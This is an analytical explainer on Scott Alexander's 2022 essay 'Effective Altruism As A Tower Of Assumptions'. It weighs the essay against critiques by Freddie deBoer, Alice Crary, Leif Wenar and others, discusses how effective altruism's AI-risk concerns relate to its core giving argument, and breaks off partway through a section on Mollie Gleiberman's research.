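# Scott Alexander's "Effective Altruism as a Tower of Assumptions" and the place of AI risk in it

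## What does the essay argue, and whom was it answering?

*Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022) is a short essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It is about effective altruism (EA), the idea of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as one's resources allow, and the movement organised around that idea. By 2022 the movement was known for some odd-sounding concerns, above all the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Alexander argues that people who think those concerns foolish should still answer the more basic claim beneath them, that anyone with money or time to spare should give some of it to others and take care that it does a lot of good. He pictures the movement's beliefs as a tower whose lower floors still stand if the top one is knocked off.

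The audio version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) is dated 24 August 2022, so the written essay appeared that day or very shortly before.

### Effective altruism in the summer of 2022

A small group of Oxford philosophers and people involved in charity coined the name "effective altruism" (EA) in 2011, according to *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). In 2016, William MacAskill, the philosopher who led the group, and other leaders of the movement defined EA as using evidence and reason to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on the answer. His more careful 2018 definition, written for academic use, combines a research project on how to do the most good with a given unit of resources and a practical project that applies the findings. It tentatively interprets "the good" in a way philosophers call impartial and welfarist, meaning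 that what matters is how well lives go, and everybody's life matters equally. Neither definition includes a duty to give anything away.

The duty comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1971 with the refugees of the Bangladesh war in mind. The essay asks the reader to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you have to wade in, even though it will muddy your clothes. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a person who can save a stranger's life abroad with little sacrifice has the same duty as the passer-by. MacAskill read the essay at eighteen, and Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) credits it with leading him to EA.

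Singer's argument is awkward because after the first child there is always another one. The movement's working answer was to give a fixed share of income. Giving What We Can, a society MacAskill founded with the philosopher Toby Ord, asks its members to pledge 10%. Some people pledge much more, and The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes a Boston couple who pledged half. Many donors choose where to give by relying on GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good each does per dollar and mostly recommends unglamorous health programmes in poor countries.

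Longtermism came later and is much more contentious. MacAskill defines it as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of the present; strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. The argument is that future people matter as much as present ones, there could be enormously many of them, and what we do now can change how their lives go. An existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) then looks like about the worst thing there is, because it threatens all of those lives at once. MacAskill ranks engineered pathogens and misaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI with the wrong goals) as the most severe extinction threats.

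MacAskill made this case to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and received far more publicity than moral philosophy usually does. On 9 and 10 August, users of the EA Forum (2022), the movement's main discussion site, posted links to a New Yorker profile of him, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times and a Time cover story, and one user asked how local groups should use the attention. By 25 August, another EA Forum post (2022) had reported that the book was a New York Times bestseller. Many readers must have first encountered EA through its thinking about the far future, rather than through causes such as malaria nets.

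### Freddie deBoer's complaint

Freddie deBoer, an American essayist and Marxist, is the only critic Alexander quotes by name. A reader linked to deBoer's *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem* on the EA Forum on 10 August, two weeks before Alexander's essay.

DeBoer's article is friendlier than its reputation suggests. He thinks doing good well is a worthwhile project, and he says he has learned a great deal from EA people about the failings of nonprofits. But he can't stand the idea that this project is a discovery. Every religion and every moral philosophy, he argues, has distinguished between doing good well and doing it badly, so a movement that defines itself by that aim hasn't explained how it differs from them. In his view, it differs in its collection of positions about what works and what matters, which EA people present as a method because that sounds more impressive than a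 list of opinions.

DeBoer then divides the positions into two groups. He thinks the correct ones are great, but that some are so obvious that the movement deserves no credit for them. He calls the interesting, provocative ones "insane and bad". His example is an argument for exterminating predators because they kill herbivores, which he says he found within ten minutes of first googling the term, though he could no longer find the link. *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, a reply on the newsletter American Dreaming, identifies it as a twelve-year-old piece about one philosophy professor's opinion. DeBoer also suggests, in passing, that a rule that leads to such a conclusion can't be a very good one.

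DeBoer anticipates the objection that his examples are unrepresentative. He says he would plead guilty to picking out the nuts if extreme positions weren't so common in EA circles, and he thinks they are common because those circles reward novelty. He compares EA rhetoric to a man at a party who gives a startling opinion about a band and then watches your face for a reaction. People in the movement often tell, as a point in its favour, the story of a newcomer who looks into EA and is soon reading about whether insects are sentient, but deBoer takes this as a sign of immaturity. He also quotes Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who had written happily about how "deeply weird and fascinating" EA gatherings can be, and asks whether Matthews would still be so happy if the best way to solve some problems turned out to be hiring bureaucrats, negotiating with local governments and filing reports.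 He would like people to treat EA as a tool, like a shovel, that they use and put down.

The evidence for this is weak, consisting of one half-remembered search, one trope and one enthusiastic journalist. The first reply beneath the article, which appears to be Alexander's own, compares spending. GiveWell was directing about $500 million a year, mostly to deworming, malaria nets and cash grants, while the writer guessed that all the research and discussion of carnivore eradication in history had cost under $500,000. Even if that guess were ten times too low, GiveWell's figure would still be far larger. The comparison shows what EA mostly funds, but it doesn't address deBoer's complaint, which was about what people in EA social circles are admired for.

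In the same reply, the writer concedes that the real difference between EA and ordinary kindness is "something like utilitarianism", the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Without it, the writer says, talk of doing the *most* good isn't fully coherent. The 24 August essay requires its reader to accept much less than that.

### The mock questions

Alexander begins by describing an essay he says his friends won't let him publish, a guide to answering common criticisms of EA "In Your Head Only, Definitely Never Do This In Real Life". This lets him deliver rude retorts and disown them at the same time. The critics in the four exchanges that follow are unnamed, but it isn't hard to find people who held views like theirs.

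The first objection is to donations to "weird sci-fi charities". Alexander responds by asking whether the critic donates 10% of their income to normal ones. The complaint was widespread enough that even the American Dreaming reply, which defends EA, lists excessive concern about out-of-control AI among the valid criticisms of the movement.

The second criticism calls longtermism an excuse for not helping people today, and Alexander responds by asking whether the critic is doing so. Émile Torres had attacked longtermism in Salon four days before the essay appeared. The worry continued into October, when MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) ran under a headline describing a movement in which "the far future counts a lot more than the present".

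The third thinks charity distracts from the hard work of systemic change, and Alexander asks whether they are working hard to produce any. People on the left have long objected that philanthropy treats the symptoms of bad institutions and leaves the institutions alone. This objection would be natural for a Marxist, and *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* raises the possibility that it lies behind deBoer's hostility. But deBoer doesn't make it in the article Alexander quotes, and he spends much of that article praising dull, incremental work.

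The last critic brings up exotic scenarios in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. Alexander asks whether the critic donates 10% to poor people who are not in those scenarios. DeBoer had just made a similar argument in a follow-up, as had the writer Erik Hoel in *Why I am not an effective altruist*, which describes the movement's utilitarian origins as containing a poison that its members must choose whether to dilute. Alexander's reply is less effective against Hoel, who already accepts the case for the donations. In a sequel, *We owe the future, but why?*, Hoel summed up his view that EA is good in practice but rests on bad philosophical reasoning.

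All four answers change the subject from the movement to the person criticising it, which The New Atlantis calls a refrain of Alexander's. He doesn't really use this as a rebuttal. It would be a fallacy if he did, since longtermism could be an excuse for neglecting the living even if the person who says so has never given any money. He grants straight away that many people will answer yes to every question, "In which case, fine!" He wants to raise a suspicion about the others, which he explains with a comparison.

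### The Bible translation and the core

Alexander imagines an atheist telling a Christian that Christianity is stupid because the New International Version of the Bible contains serious translation errors. The Christian might ask whether he could just use a different translation, or go on worshipping Jesus and loving his fellow man while accepting that he has probably misread some passages. He might then wonder why the atheist hadn't thought of this. Perhaps the errors are a pretext, and the atheist hasn't mentioned his real objection.

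The comparison makes two points. The first is that translation errors don't refute Christianity, because a much smaller change than abandoning the religion would deal with them. Readers can check this without knowing anything about the atheist. The second is about sincerity, so it depends on who is objecting. It fits someone who cites AI risk as the reason for never giving to anyone, but it doesn't fit deBoer well, because he calls doing good well a worthy project in his opening lines and never offers the tigers as a reason not to give.

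In Alexander's comparison, the counterpart to Christianity is the core of EA, which he identifies with the drowning child argument. He argues that the world is full of death and suffering, and that your money or time could fix more of it than you think. He cites "one controversial analysis" that puts the cost of saving a life at $5,000, in line with GiveWell's estimates. Giving everything would drive you crazy, he says, but if you give only when you feel like it, you will probably forget. So you look for a systematic way to commit some share of your effort between 0% and 100%, traditionally 10%, and then ask how to make that share do as much good as possible. "This is effective altruism, the rest is just commentary," he concludes, borrowing the line from the story of Rabbi Hillel, who summed up the Torah in a sentence for an impatient convert.

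This core is softer than Singer's argument and differs from MacAskill's definitions. Singer held that we should give far more than people normally consider generous. Alexander limits this demand early, on the ground that nobody could live with the full version. He starts with personal obligation, which MacAskill left out. His summary doesn't mention impartiality, which MacAskill's academic definition specifies, although the pond story suggests it.

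Everything else goes into the commentary: leaders such as MacAskill and Ord, institutions such as the Open Philanthropy Project (a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell), and a literature that runs from malaria prevention through animal welfare to "speculative scenarios about AI apocalypse". Alexander says none of this is above criticism, but he claims that a successful criticism leaves you back at the basic tenets.

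### The tower, floor by floor

Here the tower comes in. Destroy the foundation and the whole thing falls. Destroy the top floor and all the others are still standing. Alexander then gives the sentence he most wants to take apart: "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism." Both halves might be true, he says, but the "so" between them isn't. The case for buying malaria nets makes no use of any premise about AI, so a refutation of AI risk can't touch it. (Whether AI risk belongs at the top is a separate matter; in April of the same year Alexander had himself argued that one needn't be a longtermist to worry about it.)

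The tower is a picture in the original post, and the text describes its floors from the top down, starting with deBoer's example of killing predators. Alexander doubts that support for killing them is common in EA, but supposes for the sake of argument that it is.

| If you reject this | Alexander says you can still do this |
|---|---|
| Killing predators to spare their prey | Spend 10% of your income on normal animal causes, such as ending factory farming |
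| Animal welfare as a cause | Give 10% to poor people in developing countries |
| The 10% figure and the focus on distant people | Give some amount of money or time to poor people in your own country, in a systematic, considered way |

Alexander also answers deBoer's criticism that the movement's sound ideas are too obvious to credit to anyone. If ideas like giving a tenth of your income to the global poor are so obvious, he asks, "how come so few other people do them?" His reply shifts the meaning of "obvious". DeBoer meant that nobody would dispute the ideas, while Alexander points out that hardly anybody acts on them. Both can be true, and if they are, a movement that gets people to act could be useful without having any original ideas.

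Alexander uses AI risk to show why objecting to one cause doesn't justify rejecting effective altruism, but he leaves it out when he works down through the tower's assumptions, using animals and poverty as his examples instead. Readers have to work out for themselves where AI risk belongs in the tower and which assumptions it depends on.

The bottom assumption is the hardest to reject, but it also requires very little and looks the least like effective altruism as its founders describe it. By this point Alexander has given up the 10%, the global poor and any requirement to treat strangers abroad like neighbours. He still requires deliberation. His example of what doesn't count is seeing an advertisement for March of Dimes, an American charity for mothers and babies, at the supermarket and handing over your spare change. A person who gave every month to a carefully chosen local shelter would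 pass, but would still fall short of MacAskill's academic definition, which requires the most good, impartially considered.

Alexander tells anyone who isn't doing even this much that their quarrel with EA is over whatever is stopping them from giving, not the culture around Open Philanthropy. He says they may also have an interesting point about that culture, just as a Christian may have views on Bible translations, but they shouldn't mistake it for a "real crux", a point that would change their conclusion if it were settled the other way.

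### "You caught me"

Near the end, Alexander returns to the unpublishable essay. A critic says that, apart from their personal obligations, it is important to call out the harm EA does as a movement. Alexander reverses this, replying that, apart from any criticism of the movement, it is important to ask whether you personally should be giving 10% of your income to the poorest people in the world.

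He then turns serious and says that debating which people and institutions should gain or lose status is fun, and that he does it himself, but that it seems less important to him than how we should live. At least one reader, Wei Dai, took this as an invitation to question EA's foundations. Three days later, Dai's *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022) quoted the passage and linked to two older posts on those basic ethical questions, which Dai thought many people in EA had never read.

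When the dialogue resumes, the critic objects that EA has moved on from the 10% pledge and now tells people to look for an altruistic career. The objection had some basis. MacAskill's new book calls choosing a career by far the most important decision for a person's lifetime impact, and MIT Technology Review reported that the movement treated it as no less important than choosing where to donate. Alexander's respondent is unmoved and asks whether the critic is pursuing an altruistic career. The critic says no, because all the careers on the list are stupid and won't help anybody. The respondent then asks whether the critic is donating 10% of their income.

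The critic then makes the best objection in the essay, that Alexander equivocates between "effective altruism", a specific and flawed community, and altruism itself, which lets him deflect every possible criticism. Alexander answers "You caught me" and repeats his usual question, whether the critic gives a tenth of their income to the world's poorest people, and if not, why not. The exchange is a joke, but the accusation is fair, since he has met every remark about the community with a question about the critic's own giving. DeBoer made a similar charge in earnest the following year, when he called EA "a shell game". Alexander quoted the charge on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) before replying to it.

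The critic finally relents, in capital letters, and starts giving 10% to charity. In his last line, Alexander tells them to donate more effectively. This is the second half of the core of effective altruism as he describes it, and deBoer had found it too banal to be worth saying.

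## Does rejecting an upper floor leave the lower ones standing?

Alexander's complaint about the "so" is a point of logic. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

1. Each upper floor follows from the base (give a considered share of your money or time to helping others, and make it go far) together with some further assumptions.
2. If an upper floor is false, the base and those further assumptions can't all be true.
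3. The mistake could lie entirely in the further assumptions.
4. So showing that an upper floor is false doesn't show that the base is false.

The argument is valid, and it is enough to answer many critics. For example, a critic might dismiss AI risk because they think no machine will ever be able to overpower humanity. That critic denies one assumption, and the lower floors don't rely on it.

DeBoer's objection about predators starts instead from the conclusion. Without identifying a bad step in the argument for exterminating them, he looks at where it ended up and asks "of what use was the rule?" This is a respectable way to reason. One commenter beneath Alexander's essay compared it to the usual reaction to Zeno's paradox, the ancient argument that nothing can move. We are sure that argument contains a mistake, even if we can't say where. Similarly, someone who finds the extermination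 of tigers monstrous can conclude that a premise must be false without knowing which one. The base of the tower is one of the premises, so there is some reason to doubt it too.

### How much doubt reaches the base

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose you start out 90% confident in the base, and the absurd conclusion is true exactly when the base and one added assumption are both true. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the base is then true in 900.

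If the added assumption has a 30% chance of being true given the base, both are true in 270 of the 1,000 cases, and the conclusion is false in the other 730. The base is still true in 630 of those 730. So after rejecting the conclusion outright, you should still be about 86% confident in the base.

If the assumption instead has a 95% chance, both it and the base hold in 855 of 1,000 cases. The conclusion is false in the other 145, and the base is true in only 45 of those, so rejecting the conclusion should lower your confidence in the base to about 31%. In general, if *b* is the probability of the base and *a* is the probability of the assumption given the base, rejecting the conclusion leaves the base with a probability of *b*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ab*).

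Rejecting an upper floor therefore leaves the lower ones safe only where the added assumptions are doubtful. It also helps if there are several of them. A single added assumption at 90% would leave the base with a probability of about 47%, but three, each 90% likely given the ones before, would leave it at about 71%, because the mistake could be in more places.

The comment thread also makes a bolder claim, which doesn't hold in general, that the more absurd the conclusion is, the further back the mistake probably lies. It does seem right in an extreme case. Suppose someone told you that the two of you agree on everything except a narrow factual question, whether Kamala Harris or Pol Pot would make the better leader of the Democratic Party. You would decide that you had never agreed about much, since no ordinary disagreement over facts could lead to such different answers. But once you have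 rejected a conclusion completely, finding it even more repulsive doesn't change the calculations above. Where the mistake probably lies depends on how solid the steps in between looked.

The assumptions that lead from helping people to killing predators look shaky, for reasons deBoer himself gives. He points out that killing all the carnivores might threaten more animal lives than it saved, which denies a factual assumption, and that you shouldn't kill animals if you can avoid it, which denies a moral one. Both objections count against the upper part of the tower, where Alexander wants to put the blame for the absurd result, and not against helping people.

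Confident members of the movement should worry more. If they think that anyone who cares about strangers must, on reflection, accept strong longtermism, they can't also tell a sceptic that rejecting it leaves the lower floors intact, because on their own view rejecting it badly weakens those floors.

Whether the base leads to the absurd conclusion also depends on how strong its assumptions are. A rule that required killing tigers would have to be something like "always do whatever most reduces suffering", which is far stronger than anything Alexander asks for. Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that effective altruism doesn't need such a rule. He calls its underlying idea "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among your central projects in life. You can hold that view while having other projects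 and believing that some ways of harming one creature to benefit another are simply wrong. To get from beneficentrism to killing tigers, you would have to add the assumption that no such limit protects them.

This protects the base but has a drawback, which a commenter explained using an essay Alexander had written four years earlier. Trains on different lines of the San Francisco area's rail system share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, and then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories can also agree for a while and then diverge. A Christian and a utilitarian may both buy malaria nets and not notice that they disagree until the subject of tigers comes up. The Christian can go on buying nets, but the two have been giving for different reasons all along. People who reject the upper floors may therefore share a practice with those who accept them, but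 not the principle behind it.

### Crary and "the most good"

Other critics attack the lower floors directly. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Alice Crary objects to the idea that a person can survey the world from no particular standpoint and work out which action does the most good. Her alternative draws on the Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. On this view, values are part of the social world, and you need a developed moral sensibility to see them. Acting rightly means responding justly to your circumstances. This sometimes means improving people's welfare, but it can also mean something else, such as giving people what they are owed. Crary denies that the result is then morally worse because you produced less welfare, since there is no overall score by which to rank it.

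Crary connects this to a political complaint that economists and political theorists had already made, that effective altruists favour programmes whose effects are easy to count over attempts to change institutions. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators. Of the eight farmed-animal groups it recommended for 2019, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming and two focused more on changing the system. Crary fears that improving conditions helps the industry to last. Effective altruists tend to reply that they could correct the bias with better measurement. She thinks they couldn't, because judging a political struggle takes the engaged, partial understanding that they set aside under their method.

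The best reply comes from Chappell, although he is answering later work that Crary wrote with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. He argues that if your total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than the safer alternatives, effective altruism implies that you should work for it. If your evidence doesn't suggest that, you have no grounds for calling it the better option. He doesn't think the evidence has to come from randomised trials, which compare people who receive a programme with similar people who don't. Somebody who believes that civil rights activism has a record of vastly improving society can cite that record in favour of similar activism now. Any estimate of the value of that activism would be rough, but effective altruists already make rough estimates of the value of humanity's whole future.

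This argument works well against the complaint about measurement, but it assumes what Crary disputes in her deeper objection. Calling one option "a better bet" presupposes a common scale for comparing a protest movement with a crate of malaria nets.

But the base may not need that scale. Crary accepts that it is often right to aim to improve other people's welfare, so she doesn't dispute the first half of the base. The second half, making your help go far, may need only comparisons between similar things. Chappell discusses the head of Oxfam GB, who worried in 2016 that effective altruism would have his charity abandon children in South Sudan for children in Bangladesh, where schooling is much cheaper to provide. Suppose the choice is between teaching 100 children in South Sudan and 1,000 in Bangladesh. Chappell says that some children go without school either way, and that choosing South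 Sudan leaves 900 more without it. Crary could answer that the South Sudanese children may have a special claim, and perhaps they do. But that would be an argument about this case, and it wouldn't make the difference between 100 and 1,000 meaningless.

### Whether the money helps

The base also relies on the factual claim that your money can do other people good. In remarks posted online, Crary (2024) observed in response to this claim that aid experts knew before effective altruism existed that success in trials doesn't guarantee success in real life. She cited Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has been making a related case for years.

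Wenar's *What we owe to distant others* starts from the idea that our obligations depend partly on what we can actually do for people. It says that moral theorists tend to rely on simple assumptions about this. His essay "Poverty Is No Pond" applies the point to Peter Singer. According to *Risky Giving*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Wenar faults Singer for being too optimistic about how much anyone knows about the effects of giving to various charities, and for failing to stress that every donation carries some risk of harming people in extreme poverty. A person pulling a toddler out of a pond doesn't face that uncertainty or that risk.

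Wenar criticised effective altruism again in 2024, and Eric Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, follows the resulting dispute. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew took Wenar to be making two claims: that charities recommended by GiveWell do harm as well as good, and that it is uncertain how much of each they will do, which has led evaluators to withdraw some endorsements in the past. Pettigrew replied that neither justifies giving up on effective altruism. Most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so donors who kept to places they knew well would abandon the people in greatest need. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism*, a post on the EA Forum, says more bluntly that its writer could accept every one of Wenar's claims and still think the movement and the charities he criticised were good.

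Pettigrew's reply is persuasive if you only care about the balance of good and harm, but many people think it can be wrong to put one person at serious risk to help another, even if the good outweighs the harm. Theron Pummer (2016), in *Risky Giving*, an article that shares its title with the blog post, argues that plausible versions of this view still allow giving to at least some of the charities that effective altruists recommend. This is the better reply, because it meets the objection without requiring anyone to accept utilitarianism. But it shows only that giving is permissible, and Singer wanted to show that it is a duty.

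Schliesser thinks Pettigrew missed part of Wenar's case. On his reading, Wenar also argues that long-distance charity predictably benefits people with careers in aid, while distorting local incentives and power in ways that disadvantage the poorest. Schliesser is willing to suppose that GiveWell does more good than harm, but he doubts that the pond thought experiment is any guide to development. South Korea was very poor half a century ago and is now rich, and he is fairly confident that foreign charity had little to do with it. Changing the rules and institutions that keep countries poor takes collective action, and how one passer-by should spend their money is a bad starting point for thinking about it.

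If Wenar is right about all of it, the floor about helping poor people in developing countries collapses. The floor Alexander put beneath it, for people who would rather help in their own country, would still stand. But the argument would lose what made it striking, which was how much further your money was supposed to go abroad.

Ben Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is not a no-brainer*, thinks effective altruists have weaker evidence than they believe, and that we shouldn't expect to find interventions that are both uncontroversially good and cost-effective. A real improvement on what people already do will probably be hard to explain, require expert knowledge, offend people's moral intuitions, or just seem weird. This reverses the tower's order of confidence. On this view, we should be suspicious of the plain claim that a few thousand dollars will save a life, and expect a real improvement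 to seem a bit weird.

One answer is that charity lacks the pressure that eliminates bargains elsewhere. Unlike shoppers who overpay, donors who fund a useless programme usually don't find out, because the results go to somebody else. Chappell notes that people rarely try to get the most from their moral efforts, even when one option would do orders of magnitude more good than another at the same cost. If so, good opportunities could go unfunded for years.

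The case for giving abroad does not depend much on the exact price of saving a life. Chappell accepts the estimate of about $5,000 per life, and reckons that talking one person out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities would lead to around ten more deaths a year. If the true price were ten times higher, the same donation would save one person a year, which is still a very good reason to make it. To refute the case, a critic would have to show that the programmes do almost nothing or do harm.

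### "Are you donating 10%?"

Several commenters pointed out that a critic's stinginess doesn't refute the criticism. One imagined a brilliant but drunken and selfish philosopher writing a devastating critique of effective altruism. His faults wouldn't make the critique any weaker. Another said he would happily acknowledge a generous donor as his moral superior, but would still object if all the donations went on raincoats for ducks.

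The question can be useful as a test, provided that the person answering it is honest. Suppose effective altruists dropped AI risk tomorrow. Would you start giving? If not, AI risk isn't what is stopping you, and an hour spent arguing about it won't change what you do. Chappell has a similar suspicion about hostile critics. If they accepted the principles and disagreed only about how to apply them, he says, you would expect them to call effective altruism a great idea and suggest improvements. (DeBoer comes close to doing exactly that.)

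But the test only concerns your own giving. Many critics claim instead that the movement wastes money or attracts talented people into pointless work, and whether they're right could depend on the merits of AI risk as a cause. One commenter said that he didn't give 10% and thought AI risk was silly, but that his own finances had nothing to do with whether it was a waste of charitable money.

Answering "no" doesn't prove that you secretly reject the base, either. People fail to do many things they sincerely think they should. Some commenters answered "yes", including one who had been giving more than 10% since before he heard of effective altruism and found that the movement had nothing to add. He doubted that anyone could foresee a donation's effects over centuries, and wanted fewer children to starve or be beaten now.

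Several readers asked why the figure should be 10% and not 1%, 5% or 50%. Defenders admitted it was arbitrary. They called it a compromise with human psychology and a Schelling point, meaning a figure people can settle on without negotiating because it already stands out, in this case thanks to religious tithing. A clear limit also lets anxious people stop feeling guilty. This is a fair defence of a custom, but it makes 10% a poor test of character. One critic asked about women in poor neighbourhoods who look after other people's children unpaid so the parents can work. Alexander's lowest floor accepts time as well as money, so these women could qualify, but they would still count as failures under his refrain about income.

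The assumption at the bottom of the tower, "we should help other people", is also ambiguous. One reader in the thread pointed out that nearly everyone agrees that giving to charity is good, but very few agree that *not* giving is wrong. Some commenters rejected the duty even in Singer's own example. One thought that saving the drowning child would be very good, and said he might criticise you for walking past, but denied that you were obliged to stop. Chappell relies only on the weaker reading, claiming that taking part in the project is morally better than not taking part and leaving open whether anyone has a duty to. By contrast, "Are you donating 10%? Why not?" sounds much more like an accusation.

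Some readers who liked effective altruism complained that Alexander had emphasised the wrong half of it. Religions have asked followers to give a tenth of their income for centuries, and these readers thought the new part was the instruction to compare charities. One said he could already feel guilty about not giving more before he encountered the movement, but had never come across the idea that he should consider carefully where a donation would do the most good.

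Pummer (2016), in *Whether and where to give*, offers an argument that supports them. You may be allowed to keep your money because giving it away would cost you something. But once you have decided to give away $1,000, the cost to you is the same whichever charity receives it, so it no longer excuses choosing the one that does less good. On this view, giving to the less effective charity could be wrong even when giving nothing would have been fine.

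If that is right, you can consider effectiveness before you settle how much to give, and a question about percentages can favor the person who does less good. Two people might each earn $60,000, with one giving 10% to a charity chosen out of habit and the other giving 2% to a charity that does ten times as much good per dollar. The second person does twice as much good in total, but only the first can answer yes to Alexander's question.

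## Is the base too obvious to matter, or a front for the rest?

Some readers wanted Alexander to say less about tithing and more about comparing charities, which they thought was effective altruism's real contribution. DeBoer doesn't think the movement contributed anything. He called its stated aim banal in 2022 and made that the main point of *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* (2023).

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences, describes the project as finding the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them. DeBoer starts from this description and says nobody could object to it, so it can't be a philosophy, any more than "do politics good" could be a political platform. Public ownership of industry is a real doctrine, right or wrong, because other people defend private ownership, whereas nobody defends ineffective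 charity. As in 2022, he then turns to the movement's odder concerns, among them apocalyptic AI, and concludes that effective altruism has good parts, but none of the parts peculiar to it are good.

DeBoer says you can keep the malaria prevention and clean drinking water while abandoning the "folk religion" that inspired them. A comment beneath the article, apparently his own, recommends giving up on effective altruism as an entity and pushing for efficiency inside existing charities.

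DeBoer's argument is surprisingly close to Alexander's, since both men think the lower floors of the tower can stand by themselves. Alexander infers that objecting to the concern about AI risk is no excuse for not giving, and deBoer infers that people who give don't need a movement that worries about AI risk. Those conclusions are compatible. The two men disagree about whether the giving would continue if the movement disappeared. DeBoer is confident that the people doing the mundane work would carry on.

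*In defence of effective altruism* (John Q, 2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, unintentionally gives him some support. It says that most economic research on welfare policy and development aid takes the premise of effective altruism for granted, whether under that name or not. So economists, at least, didn't need the movement. But this is weak evidence of how donors behave.

### Who does the obvious thing?

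Alexander replied at the end of November 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. He offers a definition of effective altruism in three steps, warning that he is "just mouthing off":

1. Give a fixed and considered share of your income to charity, traditionally 10%, or get a job in a charitable field.
2. Think very hard about which charities matter most, using something like consequentialist reasoning (judging actions by their results) and preferably some rough arithmetic.
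3. Actually do these things, instead of writing essays about how obvious they are.

Alexander guesses that less than a tenth of people take the first step, giving, and that less than a tenth of those take the second, thinking hard about where to give. On his numbers, fewer than one person in a hundred does both. He also thinks that less than a tenth of the people who would endorse both steps in principle get around to doing them. This third guess doesn't lower the figure to one in a thousand, because it applies only to people who already agree with both steps.

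Alexander has no data for any of this. His guess about giving looks shaky, since some churches expect a tithe and "a charitable field" includes every aid worker. His guess about thinking is easier to believe, because he wants donors to be as serious as a hedge fund manager choosing stocks, and most donors have never used a spreadsheet to decide where to give.

This is a better answer to deBoer than asking why so few people do the obvious thing, because it includes something people can reject. A donor might think loyalty to her old college is as good a reason to give as saving starving children. Crary also rejects it, because she thinks the movement's ideas of "reason" and "evidence" aren't the ordinary ones. They come from randomised trials and welfare economics, and she calls the result "a highly technical program". If she is right, deBoer's charge of banality fails.

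But this answer makes the base easier to refuse. The lowest floor of the 2022 tower required only systematic, considered giving, with no moral theory. Now Alexander has added "something like consequentialist reasoning", which deBoer can cite to support his charge that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for utilitarianism". Alexander needs a base that is distinctive enough to answer deBoer but nearly impossible for everyone else to refuse, and it's hard to have both.

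Alexander complicates his argument by adding that serious analysis, "under lots of assumptions", favours reducing existential risk. He says you can resist that conclusion by choosing other assumptions, but that anyone who hasn't felt tempted by it hasn't tried the analysis. A careful donor who has done the sums and felt no pull towards AI could fairly object to this claim, which makes the upper floors sound like where people end up if they take the lower ones seriously.

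Alexander's argument from weakness of will is more convincing. He observes that plenty of alcoholics want to quit in principle, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. He says he probably wouldn't donate much if he hadn't signed the Giving What We Can pledge, because there is always something else to spend the money on. Every year he means to research obscure charities, remembers on 27 December that he hasn't, and gives to whatever GiveWell ranks first. He calls himself a terrible vegetarian who manages only because his friends cook him Impossible Burger meatballs.

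This testimony bears directly on whether the giving would survive without the movement, but it comes from one man, and people who sign a pledge were probably inclined to give already. A proper test would compare them with similar people who never signed. Alexander also concedes that religions and political groups have their own ways of getting members to do good. Still, deBoer offers only his confidence that the good work will go on.

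The reply also addresses the accusation that Alexander switches between talking about a community and talking about an idea, which the 2022 essay had made into a joke. He now says openly that the name covers a set of ideas as well as a group of people who know each other. Bill Gates gives in line with the ideas but keeps apart from the group, so there is no clear answer to whether he counts as an effective altruist. Alexander thinks that every movement has this problem and that it's too late to rebrand.

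Alexander then worries that he is a hypocrite for judging effective altruism by its triumphs. He criticises "wokeness" for fairly small failures, although the anti-racist tradition behind it freed the slaves. One answer he tries is to judge a movement by what it would do with a little *more* power than it has now. He admits he isn't sure what that would mean for effective altruism. The answer depends a good deal on whether the extra power would go to the people buying nets or the people worrying about AI.

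### Gleiberman's two versions

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she wrote, thinks the movement promoted bed nets partly to recruit people for its AI work. Her 2023 paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, draws on four years of watching the movement's online spaces without taking part. She collected over 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them, all public: forum posts, strategy documents, grant records, tax forms and deleted web pages recovered from archives. The EA Forum supplied 849 of the 4,836. She didn't interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with each other.

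Gleiberman distinguishes between two versions of effective altruism. The public-facing version is about giving to the global poor, in the spirit of Peter Singer. The core version is about AI and existential risk, and she traces it to transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to transform human beings and were writing about these risks in the early 2000s. Both versions use the same vocabulary. For example, a newcomer takes "impartiality" to mean that a child's life matters equally wherever she is born, while a core member takes it mostly to mean that people matter equally whenever they are born. Gleiberman argues that because the words stay the same, a recruit can move from the modest claim to the radical one in small steps without noticing how far they have gone.

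The Centre for Effective Altruism described this movement with what it called the funnel model. Many people enter at the top as an "audience", and some become followers, participants and contributors. A few reach the core, where they devote their careers to effective altruism's ideas. A 2017 survey of members, which Gleiberman quotes, found that work on poverty attracted newcomers and that AI became more appealing with time.

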